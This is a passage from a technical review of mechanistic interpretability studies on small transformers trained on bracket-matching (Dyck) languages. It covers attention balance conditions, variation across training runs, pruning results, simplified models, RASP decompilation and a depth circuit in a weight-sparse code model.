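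4. If r is not zero, nr eventually dwarfs u₁ and u₂. After normalisation the two outputs become almost identical, so the network makes almost the same prediction for both prefixes and can't be right about both. Hence r must be zero. (Strictly, all its entries must be equal, since layer normalisation subtracts the mean.)
5. Setting r to zero gives W_V x′ = −exp(score(y, x) − score(y, x′)) W_V x. The value vectors don't depend on y, so the difference between the scores can't depend on it either. This is the balance condition.

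For a pair at a greater depth, the copies go inside extra brackets, as in `[ ( ) ( ) ( ) ]`. The extra brackets add the same amount for every n. The last step also needs W_V x to be nonzero, which holds for any opening bracket that the network must recall later, because a zero vector would carry no information about it.

Conversely, suppose the scores satisfy the condition. If the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, some value matrix maps each opening bracket to the vector a(t, d) and its partner to the negative of that vector, scaled to offset the difference in attention. Every matched pair then cancels, leaving a sum of the unclosed brackets' vectors with positive weights. Wen and colleagues show that an MLP with a width on the order of k²D² can convert this sum into the right probabilities.

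Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its scores are equal. Since the first layer can also compute depth by averaging, two layers of uniform attention are provably enough for Dyck-(k, D) at any length, with a causal mask and a start token but no position encodings. Allen-Zhu and Li's uniform-attention network suggests, but does not prove, that uniform attention is also enough for harder grammars.

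The assumption about the first layer makes exactly stack-like attention impossible in these networks. In `( ) ( { }`, the two round opening brackets have the same type and depth, so their first-layer vectors are identical and every second-layer head gives them equal weight. The lookup of Yao and colleagues can favour the later bracket because its second layer also receives the position. A network of that kind gives matched pairs almost no weight, so they don't have to cancel. Wen and colleagues argue that allowing richer first layers can only add solutions. That argument holds for their conclusion about variety, but it also means that accurate transformers in general don't have to meet the balance condition.

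The placement of layer normalisation also matters. A standard GPT layer adds the attention output to the residual stream before normalising the sum. With uniform attention, the useful part of that output shrinks in proportion to 1/t at position t, while the rest of the residual vector keeps its size. Even if every pair cancels perfectly, later layers have to detect a smaller difference as the string grows.

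### Small imbalances and long strings

A trained network is never perfectly balanced, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version for networks that are nearly right on strings of up to N tokens. The vector that a matched pair leaves behind can have a length of at most C/N relative to the vectors that carry the useful information, where C depends on the permitted error, the depth limit and how sharply the MLP responds to changes in its input.

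A string of N tokens can hold about N/2 pairs, so their leftovers can add up to N/2 times the length of r. Normalisation then shrinks the part that distinguishes the two prefixes by roughly the same factor. If the MLP can magnify differences only by a limited amount, that part must not become too small.

Suppose each `( )` leaves behind 1% of the length of the vector for the stack top. In a string with 13 pairs, the leftovers add up to 13% of that length, which is probably too small to disrupt the MLP. With 225 pairs, they are more than twice as long as the vector. If the pairs vary in type and depth, their leftovers may point in different directions and partly cancel. Even so, a network can be accurate at the lengths it was trained on and still fail on strings of 450 tokens because of this imbalance.

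### Networks from forty initialisations

To see which attention patterns training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. For each design, they compared the second-layer attention patterns of networks trained from 40 different random initialisations. They measured the variation between two networks as the sum of squared differences between their attention weights on the prefix `[ [ [ [ ] ] ] ] ( ( ( ( ) ) ) )`, which contains both types of bracket at every depth.

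| Networks compared | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position encodings | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, no position encodings | 2.27 |
| First layer constrained to output only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

Two trained networks with ordinary first layers therefore differed nearly as much as two random patterns. Typical patterns were also not stack-like. The random patterns are a useful baseline but not an upper limit. If two heads put all their weight on different tokens, a single row of the table contributes 2 to the variation, and this can happen in 15 of this prefix's 16 rows. Values just above 2 for the whole table suggest that the networks spread their attention over many tokens in different ways and rarely focused on different single tokens.

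Some of the variation may also be harmless. At an opening bracket, the current token is the top of the stack, and when the stack is empty there is nothing to retrieve. In this prefix, the network needs information about an earlier bracket at only six of the 16 positions, but the measure covers all 16. Variation at those six positions would be stronger evidence that the networks use different methods.

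The value of 0.24 is also surprising, because it comes from networks that satisfy the theorem's assumption about the first layer. In theory, these networks can have many different attention patterns, yet training produced similar ones from different starting points. So training doesn't necessarily find all the possible solutions equally often. Wen and colleagues did get different patterns when they changed how the constrained first layer encoded type and depth, and most of these patterns weren't stack-like. This suggests that much of the variation among the ordinary networks comes from differences in how their first layers encode the same information.

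### Training for balance

The same networks did much worse when Wen and colleagues tested them on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times as long as the training strings. The researchers also calculated each network's balance violation, the average size of the contribution a matched pair of brackets leaves in the attention output, relative to the useful part of that output. Among networks with the constrained first layer, those with larger violations tended to be less accurate on the long prefixes.

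They then added a penalty to the training objective to make the networks more balanced. For a training string s, the penalty draws a number r between 1 and D, puts r nested pairs of brackets in front of s, and compares the network's outputs on s with and without this prefix:

penalty(s) = E ‖f(s after r nested pairs) − f(s)‖²,

where f gives the scores for the next token at every position in s, and E is the average over random prefixes. A balanced prefix should never affect what follows, so a network that handles all lengths perfectly has a penalty of zero. Training with the penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 tokens.

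With D = 4, the prefix adds at most eight tokens, so the networks still never trained on strings close to 400 tokens long. They therefore probably didn't improve just because they trained on longer strings. But the result doesn't show that balanced attention was the cause. The penalty applies to the network's outputs, and changes to the first layer or the MLPs can make those outputs match, as can changes to second-layer attention. In networks with position encodings, the penalty also rewards ignoring where in the input a string starts, which would help with length generalisation by itself.

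### Networks that do attend to the stack top

Three years later, Sharma and colleagues found stack-like attention in the second layer of nearly all their networks. To check whether this depended on the random initialisation, they trained three more networks on Dyck-(20, 10) and two more on Dyck-(40, 18).

Sharma and colleagues report one additional network that chose closing brackets about as accurately as the others, but the attention in its first layer had specialised instead of that in its second. They treat whether the solution is unique as an open question, and don't describe what the first layer does.

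Whatever it does, it can't be an exact lookup of the stack top. Consider these two prefixes:

```
( ( [ ] ) { }
( ( [ { } { }
```

The stack top is the round bracket at position 1 in the upper string and the square bracket at position 3 in the lower one. A first-layer attention score depends only on the two tokens and their positions. Both strings have the same tokens at positions 1, 3 and 7, so if a head at position 7 scores position 1 above position 3 in one string, it does so in the other. The exceptional network must either find the bracket type in some other way, perhaps by combining information from several positions, or fail on some strings.

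In the one network that was an exception in the experiment with English-like sentences, information about the subject travelled partly through the first layer. Masking the link to the subject in both layers disrupted the prediction, but masking it only in the second layer did not. A first-layer head has an easier task here than with brackets, because the subject comes before all the distracting nouns in every sentence, so the network can presumably find it by position.

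The exception shows that the masking experiment can be misleading. If Sharma and colleagues had trained only this network and masked only its second layer, they could have concluded that attention to the subject was unimportant.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies used quite different languages, networks and measurements.

| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Dyck-(2, 4) | Dyck-(20, 10) to Dyck-(40, 18) |
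| Training strings | under 28 tokens | 22 to 512 tokens for Dyck-(20, 10), with a mean of 146.5 |
| Position encodings | linear in the position, or none | a learned vector for each position |
| Initialisations | 40 per design | one to four per language at width 64 |
| Measurement | differences across the whole attention pattern | weight on the stack top at closing brackets |

Several of these differences could explain why one set of networks attended to the stack top and the other mostly didn't. Neither study tested any of these explanations.

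Cancellation may take up too much space when there are many types of bracket. With a separate coordinate for each type and depth, the averaging solution needs kD coordinates, which is 8 for Dyck-(2, 4), 200 for Dyck-(20, 10) and 720 for Dyck-(40, 18). The networks of Sharma and colleagues had widths of 16 to 64. Overlapping vectors would save space but would be harder for the MLP to separate. A lookup needs far less space because it copies the type of a single bracket.

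Long strings may also push training towards sharp attention to one token, which avoids diluting the useful signal. Uniform attention divides that signal by up to 27 in the shorter strings and by up to 512 in the longer ones. Normalisation can't fully restore it in the networks of Sharma and colleagues, because these networks normalise after adding the attention output to the residual stream.

The number of bracket types and string length can't be the whole explanation, though. The networks that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on short Dyck-2 strings had stack-like attention only if the strings began with a start token.

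Position encodings may matter because the lookup has to choose the later of two brackets at the same depth. A learned vector for each position makes this easy. But Wen and colleagues found almost as much variation in attention patterns with a linear encoding as with none, so position information alone doesn't make networks converge on a lookup.

The remaining explanation is that the results differ less than they seem to. Two networks could both attend to the stack top wherever they need it and differ everywhere else, and the measure used by Wen and colleagues would still count those irrelevant differences. But heads often miss the stack top in the published patterns, so this probably doesn't account for everything. The number of initialisations also matters, because three or four networks may all fall into the most common group of solutions even if others exist, while forty reveal a range.

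A direct test would train one architecture on both kinds of language, change one factor at a time, and mask attention to the stack top in every network. If the networks with diffuse attention stayed accurate after masking, they would have to rely on something other than the lookup.

### Networks that follow different rules

Networks that give the same answers on every familiar kind of string can still give different answers on new kinds. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a task to expose such differences. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as valid or invalid, but left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as `) (`. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly either by checking the nesting or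 by comparing the two counts.

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kind seen in training. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 of the strings omitted from training. A network that checks nesting should reject all of these strings, while one that compares counts should accept them all.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every omitted string | Rejected at least 90% |
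|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The one-layer networks' failure is consistent with the counting construction for Dyck-1, which uses a second layer to check whether the depth ever went negative.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks judged the omitted strings by their first bracket, accepting those that started with `(` and rejecting those that started with `)`. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would accept half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is a remnant from early in training that the networks learned to suppress only on familiar strings. In support of this, all 18 had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused circuits.

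*Patterning* (2026) uses the same task and describes the networks as falling into distinct counting and nesting clusters. This fits the extremes, but many of the deeper networks lie between them. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every omitted string, and most of the two- and three-layer networks rejected some of these strings but fewer than 90%. These intermediate networks may be applying the nesting rule imperfectly or combining several cues.

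The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference, but weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in those with one or three layers. The random initialisation and the order of the training data mattered about equally. Changing just one of them sometimes shifted a network's rejection rate for omitted strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### Predicting a rule from attention

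Li and colleagues also asked whether attention on familiar strings reveals which rule a network will follow on the omitted ones. They examined how the end-of-string token distributes its attention. A bracket counts as a violation if the depth there is below zero. In `( ) ) ( ) )`, for example, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and −2, so positions 3, 5 and 6 are violations. The researchers called a head hierarchical if, in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions, some threshold on the attention weight separates the two.

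Almost all these heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to the positions with violations. Sign-matching heads did so only when the string ended below zero, and otherwise gave more weight to the positions without violations.

Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the omitted strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. The other 32% did so without one, as we would expect from the balance condition. The pattern is therefore good evidence that a network checks nesting, but its absence is weak evidence that the network doesn't.

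To test whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted, the researchers forced every head in a network to use uniform attention. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the omitted strings, as expected if those heads help check the nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so these heads work against the nesting rule even though they are just as closely associated with it. Replacing each head's attention with its average, or changing one head at a time, gave the same result.

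A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the omitted strings. The researchers grouped networks in this experiment by how their heads behaved on the omitted strings, so two networks that look the same on familiar data may belong to different groups.

On familiar strings, forcing uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but are unreliable on others. At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Every invalid string of the familiar kind has unequal counts of opening and closing brackets, and a network can compare those counts using uniform attention. The ablation could therefore destroy a network's ability to check nesting without affecting its accuracy on any string for which counting is enough. Under either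 explanation, unchanged accuracy on familiar strings after an ablation is weak evidence that a head does nothing.

### Longer training

Networks can also change their method long after their accuracy on familiar strings has stopped improving. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found this in transformers with 2 to 10 layers trained on three tasks, including predicting closing brackets in Dyck-(20, 10). They trained ten networks of each depth on 200,000 bracket strings for 400,000 steps.

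Murty and colleagues tested generalisation on strings with new structures. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so `( [ ] )` and `[ ( ) ]` have the same structure. They measured long-distance accuracy, as Sharma and colleagues later did, by comparing the network's scores for the different closing brackets. In the best-performing design, accuracy on new structures kept rising for many thousands of steps after accuracy on familiar strings had levelled off. They call this structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

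New structures are probably longer than familiar ones on average. There are only 42 structures with ten brackets, so 200,000 training strings are likely to include them all, while most structures with 40 brackets never appear. The late improvement on the bracket task may therefore reflect better handling of long strings as well as of nesting.

The two English tasks distinguish the rules more clearly. In one, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "The dogs that do wait can move" should become "Can the dogs that do wait move?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary would start the question with "Do". The training sentences fit both rules. When accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, the networks' average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules was below 40%. With further training, it rose to almost 90%. Earlier researchers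 had reported that transformers fail this test, and Murty and colleagues attribute the failures partly to stopping training too soon.

On the English tasks, networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. Murty and colleagues found that attention became more concentrated over time in all the networks they measured, including those that never generalised, so concentrated attention did not indicate whether a network had learned the rule. Networks of the successful depth differed from the others in how closely their computation could be approximated by a tree-shaped one, in which each phrase's vector depends only on the words inside it.

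Li and colleagues' classifiers developed similarly. Networks that ended up comparing counts often adopted that rule early, while those that ended up checking the nesting often began doing so long after reaching 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Some differences between equally accurate networks may therefore reflect how far training has progressed. But training time can't explain them all, because the 270 classifiers were all trained on the same number of strings and still finished with different rules.

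Murty and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was only on the English tasks, so their results don't show whether the bracket networks moved from diffuse attention to a lookup as they improved. Saving the attention patterns throughout a long training run on Dyck-(2, 4) would help show whether the varied patterns Wen and colleagues found are an intermediate stage before stack-like attention or a stable alternative to it.

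## What single weights and simplified models fail to show

The balance condition allows accurate networks to have very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues also prove that networks that compute different functions can share a weight matrix, so someone who examined only that matrix couldn't tell which function the network computes.

### Pruning a random transformer

The proof starts from a large transformer with random weights. Pruning sets some of these weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With enough random weights to choose from, the pruned network can approximate a chosen target network. Suppose a connection in the target network has a weight of 0.37, and the random network has five routes between the corresponding points, with strengths of 0.81, −0.52, 0.23, 0.09 and −0.64. Keeping the first, second and fourth gives a total of 0.38. Each extra route doubles the number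 of possible combinations, so a tenfold gain in precision needs only a few more routes. Pensia and others proved a similar theorem for simpler networks in 2020, and Wen and colleagues extend it to attention.

The theorem applies to any target transformer whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector. The random transformer has weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and needs roughly the following size, ignoring constant factors.

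| | Target | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | L | 4L |
| Width of the residual stream | m | m log(Lm/δ) |
| Width of queries and keys | a | aL log(amLN/(εδ)) |
| Layers in each MLP | 2 | 4 |
| Width of each MLP | w | max(m, w) L log(wmLN/(εδ)) |

With probability at least 1 − δ, some pruning of the random transformer then matches the target to within ε times the size of the input, for every input of N vectors of length at most 1. The theorem also assumes an extra path around each layer normalisation, so that pruning can switch the normalisation off.

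Two layers of the random transformer are enough to reproduce one layer of the target, so reproducing the whole target takes half of the 4L layers. The proof prunes the others until they pass on their input almost unchanged. The corollary follows because these idle layers can be at any depth. Given any weight matrix in the random transformer and any two targets of the same size, such as one that predicts closing brackets and one that copies its input, the transformer can be pruned to reproduce either target while the layer containing that matrix stays idle. The matrix can then be identical in both prunings.

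### What the corollary rules out

The corollary means that no general method can use a single weight matrix to work out what a transformer computes. It doesn't show that trained networks often share matrices in this way, because it proves only that such networks exist, and ordinary training doesn't work by pruning random weights.

The shared matrix is also uninformative because its layer does nothing. In the proof, the value matrix of an idle layer is all zeros, so the layer's query and key matrices have no effect. Anyone who also checked the value matrix would notice this, but looking at more matrices doesn't always help. The pruning that makes a layer idle doesn't depend on the target, so the two networks could share every idle layer, which is half their depth, and still compute different functions. To interpret any of these matrices, a researcher has to know how the parts of the network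 connect.

Wen and colleagues accept this. They criticize "myopic" methods, which examine components one at a time, and say their criticism doesn't contradict work that tries to understand the circuit of a particular model.

They also give examples of attention patterns that look meaningful but have little to do with the task. They trained transformers to copy bracket strings, so that the output at each position was the input at that position. In a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another avoided a particular type of bracket. Copying needs no attention to other positions, because the residual stream at each position already holds the token, but a researcher might mistake these patterns for steps in a parsing algorithm. These few chosen examples don't show how common such patterns are.

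Earlier studies of language models disagreed about whether attention heads with interpretable patterns matter more than others. When researchers disabled one head at a time and left the rest unchanged, the most important heads tended not to be interpretable. When they instead retrained the network with a penalty on the number of heads, most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because each method defines "important" differently. Retraining is more realistic because it lets the remaining heads adapt, but they may then no longer do what they did in the original network.

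### Simplified keys and queries

Researchers who study a head's role in the whole network usually simplify its vectors first, for instance by plotting only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar strings. Their Dyck-(20, 10) networks had a residual stream of only 32 dimensions and one attention head per layer. They changed the second layer's attention, which looks up the top of the stack, in three ways:

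- They projected all keys and queries onto the leading singular vectors, the directions that account for most of their size in a sample of 1,000 training strings.
- They grouped the keys and queries from the same sample into clusters, and replaced each key or query with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention weight to the highest-scoring position. This change, called one-hot attention, doesn't depend on any sample.

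They then compared the original and simplified networks on four sets of 20,000 strings, again counting only long-distance closing brackets. As before, two strings have the same structure if they differ only in the types of their brackets.

| Test set | Strings | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | structures from training with new bracket types, at most 30 tokens | perfect |
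| Unseen structures, short | new structures, at most 32 tokens | nearly perfect |
| Unseen structures, long | new structures, more than 32 tokens | nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | deeper nesting than in training | about 75% |

The unseen structures are in two sets to separate the effect of new structure from that of length.

A simplified network with keys and queries reduced to four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on seen structures. Its predictions differed considerably on unseen structures, where the original was nearly perfect. Clustering produced the same kind of gap between seen and unseen structures. A simplification to eight dimensions made errors at roughly the same depths as the original, but failed on some unfamiliar strings that the original handled correctly. A researcher who checked these simplifications only on familiar strings would have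 accepted them and underestimated how well the network generalises.

This probably happens because the method ranks directions by how much they contribute to the vectors in training strings. A direction that contributes little to those vectors may still separate two brackets that compete for attention in a longer or deeper string. Similarly, the depth probe of Sharma and colleagues lost most of its accuracy when restricted to the ten directions of greatest variance.

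One-hot attention went wrong in the opposite direction. It approximated the original model well on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Unlike softmax, it can't spread weight over the wrong brackets, so the simplified model is a misleading guide to where the original fails on these strings.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code, when they tested the models on more deeply nested Java and on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the model had to use one particular feature precisely, and smaller where many nearby clues suggested the same answer.

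### Translating a network into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover the whole computation of small transformers as programs that people can read and run. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. `select` scores how strongly each position should read from each other position. `aggregate` uses those scores to combine a variable's values across positions. Element-wise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Huang and colleagues use a dialect that computes softmax averages, like a real transformer, and adds an operation called `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

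Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that short RASP programs can solve, but it was unclear whether trained networks contain such programs.

The first of the method's two steps translates the network exactly into a program. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream is a sum of contributions, each of which traces back through a sequence of attention heads to the tokens, the positions or the output of an MLP. The program has a separate variable for each of these paths. For a network with one layer and one head, it has 13 lines. Four of them are `select` lines, because the query and the key can each use either token or position. The number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network takes 56 lines and a four-layer network takes 16,201,616.

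The second step removes most of this. Each input to each operation gets a learned switch, and training rewards turning switches off but penalises changes in the network's output. A constant replaces each switched-off input. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes large groups of paths before separating them. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "match the same token" or "read the previous position". The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string each shrank to three lines.

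Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's predictions at every position in at least 90% of test strings.

### A program for brackets

The bracket networks in this study handled only one type of bracket, nested to a fixed maximum depth. At each position, they had to output every symbol that could legally come next, including an end symbol. The researchers trained them on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150.

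The network for depth 4 gave the simplest program, with four lines. It averages over all the tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. An element-wise function then allows

- an opening bracket if (opening − closing) < 4 × start,
- a closing bracket if opening > closing,
- the end of the string if opening = closing.

A trained network enforces the depth limit by comparing the other shares with the start token's share, which is the method for recovering depth described earlier.

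The program for depth 2 is longer, although it comes from a smaller network with one layer, one head and 16 dimensions. Here it is in slightly simplified notation, where A to E are tables of numbers.

```
1. s1      = select(query=token, key=token, A)
2. a1      = aggregate(s1, token)
3. new_a1  = element_wise_op(a1)
4. logits1 = project(token, B)
5. logits2 = project(a1, C)
6. logits3 = project(token, D)
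7. logits4 = project(new_a1, identity)
8. logits5 = project(E)
9. prediction = sigmoid(logits1 + logits2 + logits3
                        + logits4 + logits5)
```

Lines 1 and 2 again average over the tokens, but opening and closing brackets get different weights, so `a1` holds weighted shares instead of plain ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a closing bracket gets twice the weight of an opening bracket or the start token. The depth is then

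(opening share − closing share / 2) / start share.

| Prefix | Opening share | Closing share | Start share | Depth | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `( (` | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 | `)` |
| `( ( )` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `( )` | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | `(` or the end |

After `( ( )` the two bracket shares are equal although one bracket is still open, so simply comparing them would give the wrong answer, and the function in line 3 has to correct for the unequal weights. Lines 4 and 6 adjust the scores based on the current token, line 5 adds a contribution directly from the weighted shares, and line 8 adds a constant that favours an opening bracket. The sigmoid in line 9 converts each score separately into a yes or no, because several symbols may be legal at once. The program had a match accuracy of 1.00.

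Huang and colleagues connect the unequal weights to the unbalanced attention that Wen and colleagues warned about, which may cause errors on much longer strings. But unequal weights are harmless if the rest of the network compensates for them exactly, as in the formula above.

The program is also less transparent than its nine lines suggest. No library function could replace the operation in line 3, so it is still a small neural network. The researchers inferred what it does from sample inputs. Most operations in the published programs were likewise not replaced: library functions replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. The 14-line program for depth 12 has two such unexplained functions, which partly correct each other. After a single opening bracket, one gives a second opening bracket too low a score and the other raises it.

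### Where decompilation fails

For each task, Huang and colleagues selected the network that generalised best to longer inputs. The table shows how many of these networks they could decompile. The algorithmic tasks include sorting and copying, and the formal languages include the bracket languages.

| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
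| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The translation failed for five networks that generalised, including the depth-3 bracket network, which got every test string right. The translation requires layer normalisation to multiply by a constant instead of dividing by each vector's own standard deviation, and all five networks stopped working after that change. Dividing by the standard deviation helps recover depth from an average, so the depth-3 network may have a simple algorithm that this method can't express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss short programs in this way, but consider it uncommon.

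The researchers attribute the failures to decompile networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on a messy mix of heuristics. Six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs provide a partial test. When the researchers required a program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. Even those three programs wouldn't explain the failures on longer inputs, because layer normalisation starts to matter there and the programs no longer match the networks. Friedman and colleagues found the same problem with simplifications that were accurate on familiar inputs but wrong about unfamiliar ones.

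The main results partly share this problem. The researchers pruned the networks using inputs of up to 150 tokens, then measured the match over the same range of lengths. The networks hadn't been trained on inputs longer than 50 tokens, but the pruning had used inputs of those lengths. A stricter test would compare the programs and networks on lengths used in neither training nor pruning.

Decompilation does remove some differences that make circuits look unrelated, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step. For each of eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds, and they decompiled 56 of the 80. The ten networks for finding the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. Programs varied more for other tasks. The nine decompiled networks that copy a string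 backwards gave four different programs.

None of this tests how networks find the top of the stack, because they only have to count when there is one bracket type. Decompiling a network trained on Dyck-(2, 4) would show whether it performs a lookup, averages and cancels matched pairs, or does something else.

### Networks designed to be readable

Another option is to restrict the network before training so that it corresponds to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) introduced a method for this. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), the residual stream in these networks has a separate block of coordinates for each variable, which can take only a fixed number of values. Each component chooses which variables to read. These choices are discrete, so training uses gradient descent to adjust a probability distribution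 over them. The finished network converts directly into a program that people can examine with ordinary debugging tools.

This avoids the question of whether the program is faithful to the network, since the two are equivalent by design. But the restrictions have costs. The networks can struggle to learn tasks with longer inputs, and their programs can still be complicated and unintuitive. The method also relies on hard attention, which is less expressive than the softmax kind. A head that reads from only one position can't average over a prefix, so counting brackets needs additional kinds of component. (Holding most of a network's weights at zero during training is a less restrictive way to make it easier to read.)

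The programs also describe only networks trained in this way. Even if such a network learns to match brackets by a lookup, an ordinary transformer trained on the same strings may match them by averaging. Huang and colleagues' method is more informative about ordinary transformers because it starts from one.

### When several explanations fit

Even an analysis of the whole network may not lead to a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether the usual criteria for a good explanation pick out only one, using Boolean functions and MLPs small enough to list every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other was to start from a possible algorithm and search for a part of the network that carries it out. Neither gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one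 circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted different parts of it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might have a hidden neuron that is active unless both inputs are 0. The neuron computes OR if "active" means true and NOR if it means false, and the description of the next neuron changes to match. Both accounts predict the same output for every input and every change to the neuron. Choosing between explanations matters more when they agree on the inputs researchers tested but predict different behaviour elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether explanations need to be unique, since it may be enough that they predict what a network will do and how to change it.

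These networks were tiny and had no attention, so the results don't show how many explanations would fit a bracket transformer. They do suggest that passing one test, such as reproducing the network's outputs, is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it tests every part of an explanation at once, but its scores were hard to interpret.

A stronger test for bracket networks would compare the explanation with the network on structures, lengths and depths not used to build the explanation, and check whether both make the same mistakes. One-hot attention would fail this test on deeply nested strings, even though it is more accurate than the network.

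The other is to find an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. Cutting the link to a closing bracket would be more useful than cutting the link to the top of the stack, which a network needs whether it averages or uses a lookup. In `( ) [ { }`, suppose the final position can no longer read from the first closing bracket. If the network averages and cancels matched pairs, nothing now cancels the round opening bracket. The sum then contains both a round and a square bracket at depth 1, so the network should split its prediction between `)` and `]`. If the network uses a lookup, it should still predict `]`, because the lookup doesn't use the closing bracket.

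## Bracket circuits in models trained on text and code

Brackets appear only occasionally in ordinary text and code, and a model trained on such data must use the same heads, neurons and residual stream for brackets as for everything else it does. Since 2025, researchers have traced bracket circuits in a model trained on Python code with nearly all its weights held at zero, in seven ordinary language models, and in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Two of these studies test depth, using a single type of bracket and asking how many must close. The Pythia study also tests the type of the bracket on top of the stack.

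### A depth signal in a weight-sparse model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a person to follow. For each of 20 tasks, they then pruned a model by freezing as many parts as possible at their average activation while keeping the error low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicted code equally well.

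In one task, the model must close a flat list such as `[1, 2` with `]` and a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` with `]]`. Each ending is a single token, so the model has to determine the nesting depth in one prediction. The model's circuit for this task works in three steps.

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three coordinates of the residual stream, which serve as detectors for opening brackets.
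2. A head in layer 2 adds the three detectors into one value. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it averages this value over the context, as the uniform-attention counting networks do. It writes the average to a single coordinate.
3. A head in layer 4 uses that coordinate as its query. If the query is large enough, the head writes a signal for `]]`.

The threshold in step 3 comes from an attention sink, here a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. Weight that goes to the sink adds nothing to the head's output. With a single key, a score 5 points below the sink's gives the key 0.7% of the weight, and a score 5 points above gives it 99.3%, so a fairly small change in the average can switch the head on.

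Gao and colleagues call the averaged signal "list depth", but in their account of the circuit, closing brackets don't subtract from it, so it measures the density of opening brackets in the context. This density is a usable guide to depth when the lists are short and of similar length.

### Errors that follow from averaging

Averaging worked at any length for Dyck-1 because only the sign of the average mattered. This circuit has to distinguish one open bracket from two, so it needs the size of the average, and the size depends on how many tokens are in the context. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.)

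| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Nested list with one long row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray `[` | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

The bracket network that Huang and colleagues decompiled for depth 4 avoids this problem by comparing the bracket shares with the start token's share, which shrinks at the same rate, whereas the sink is constant.

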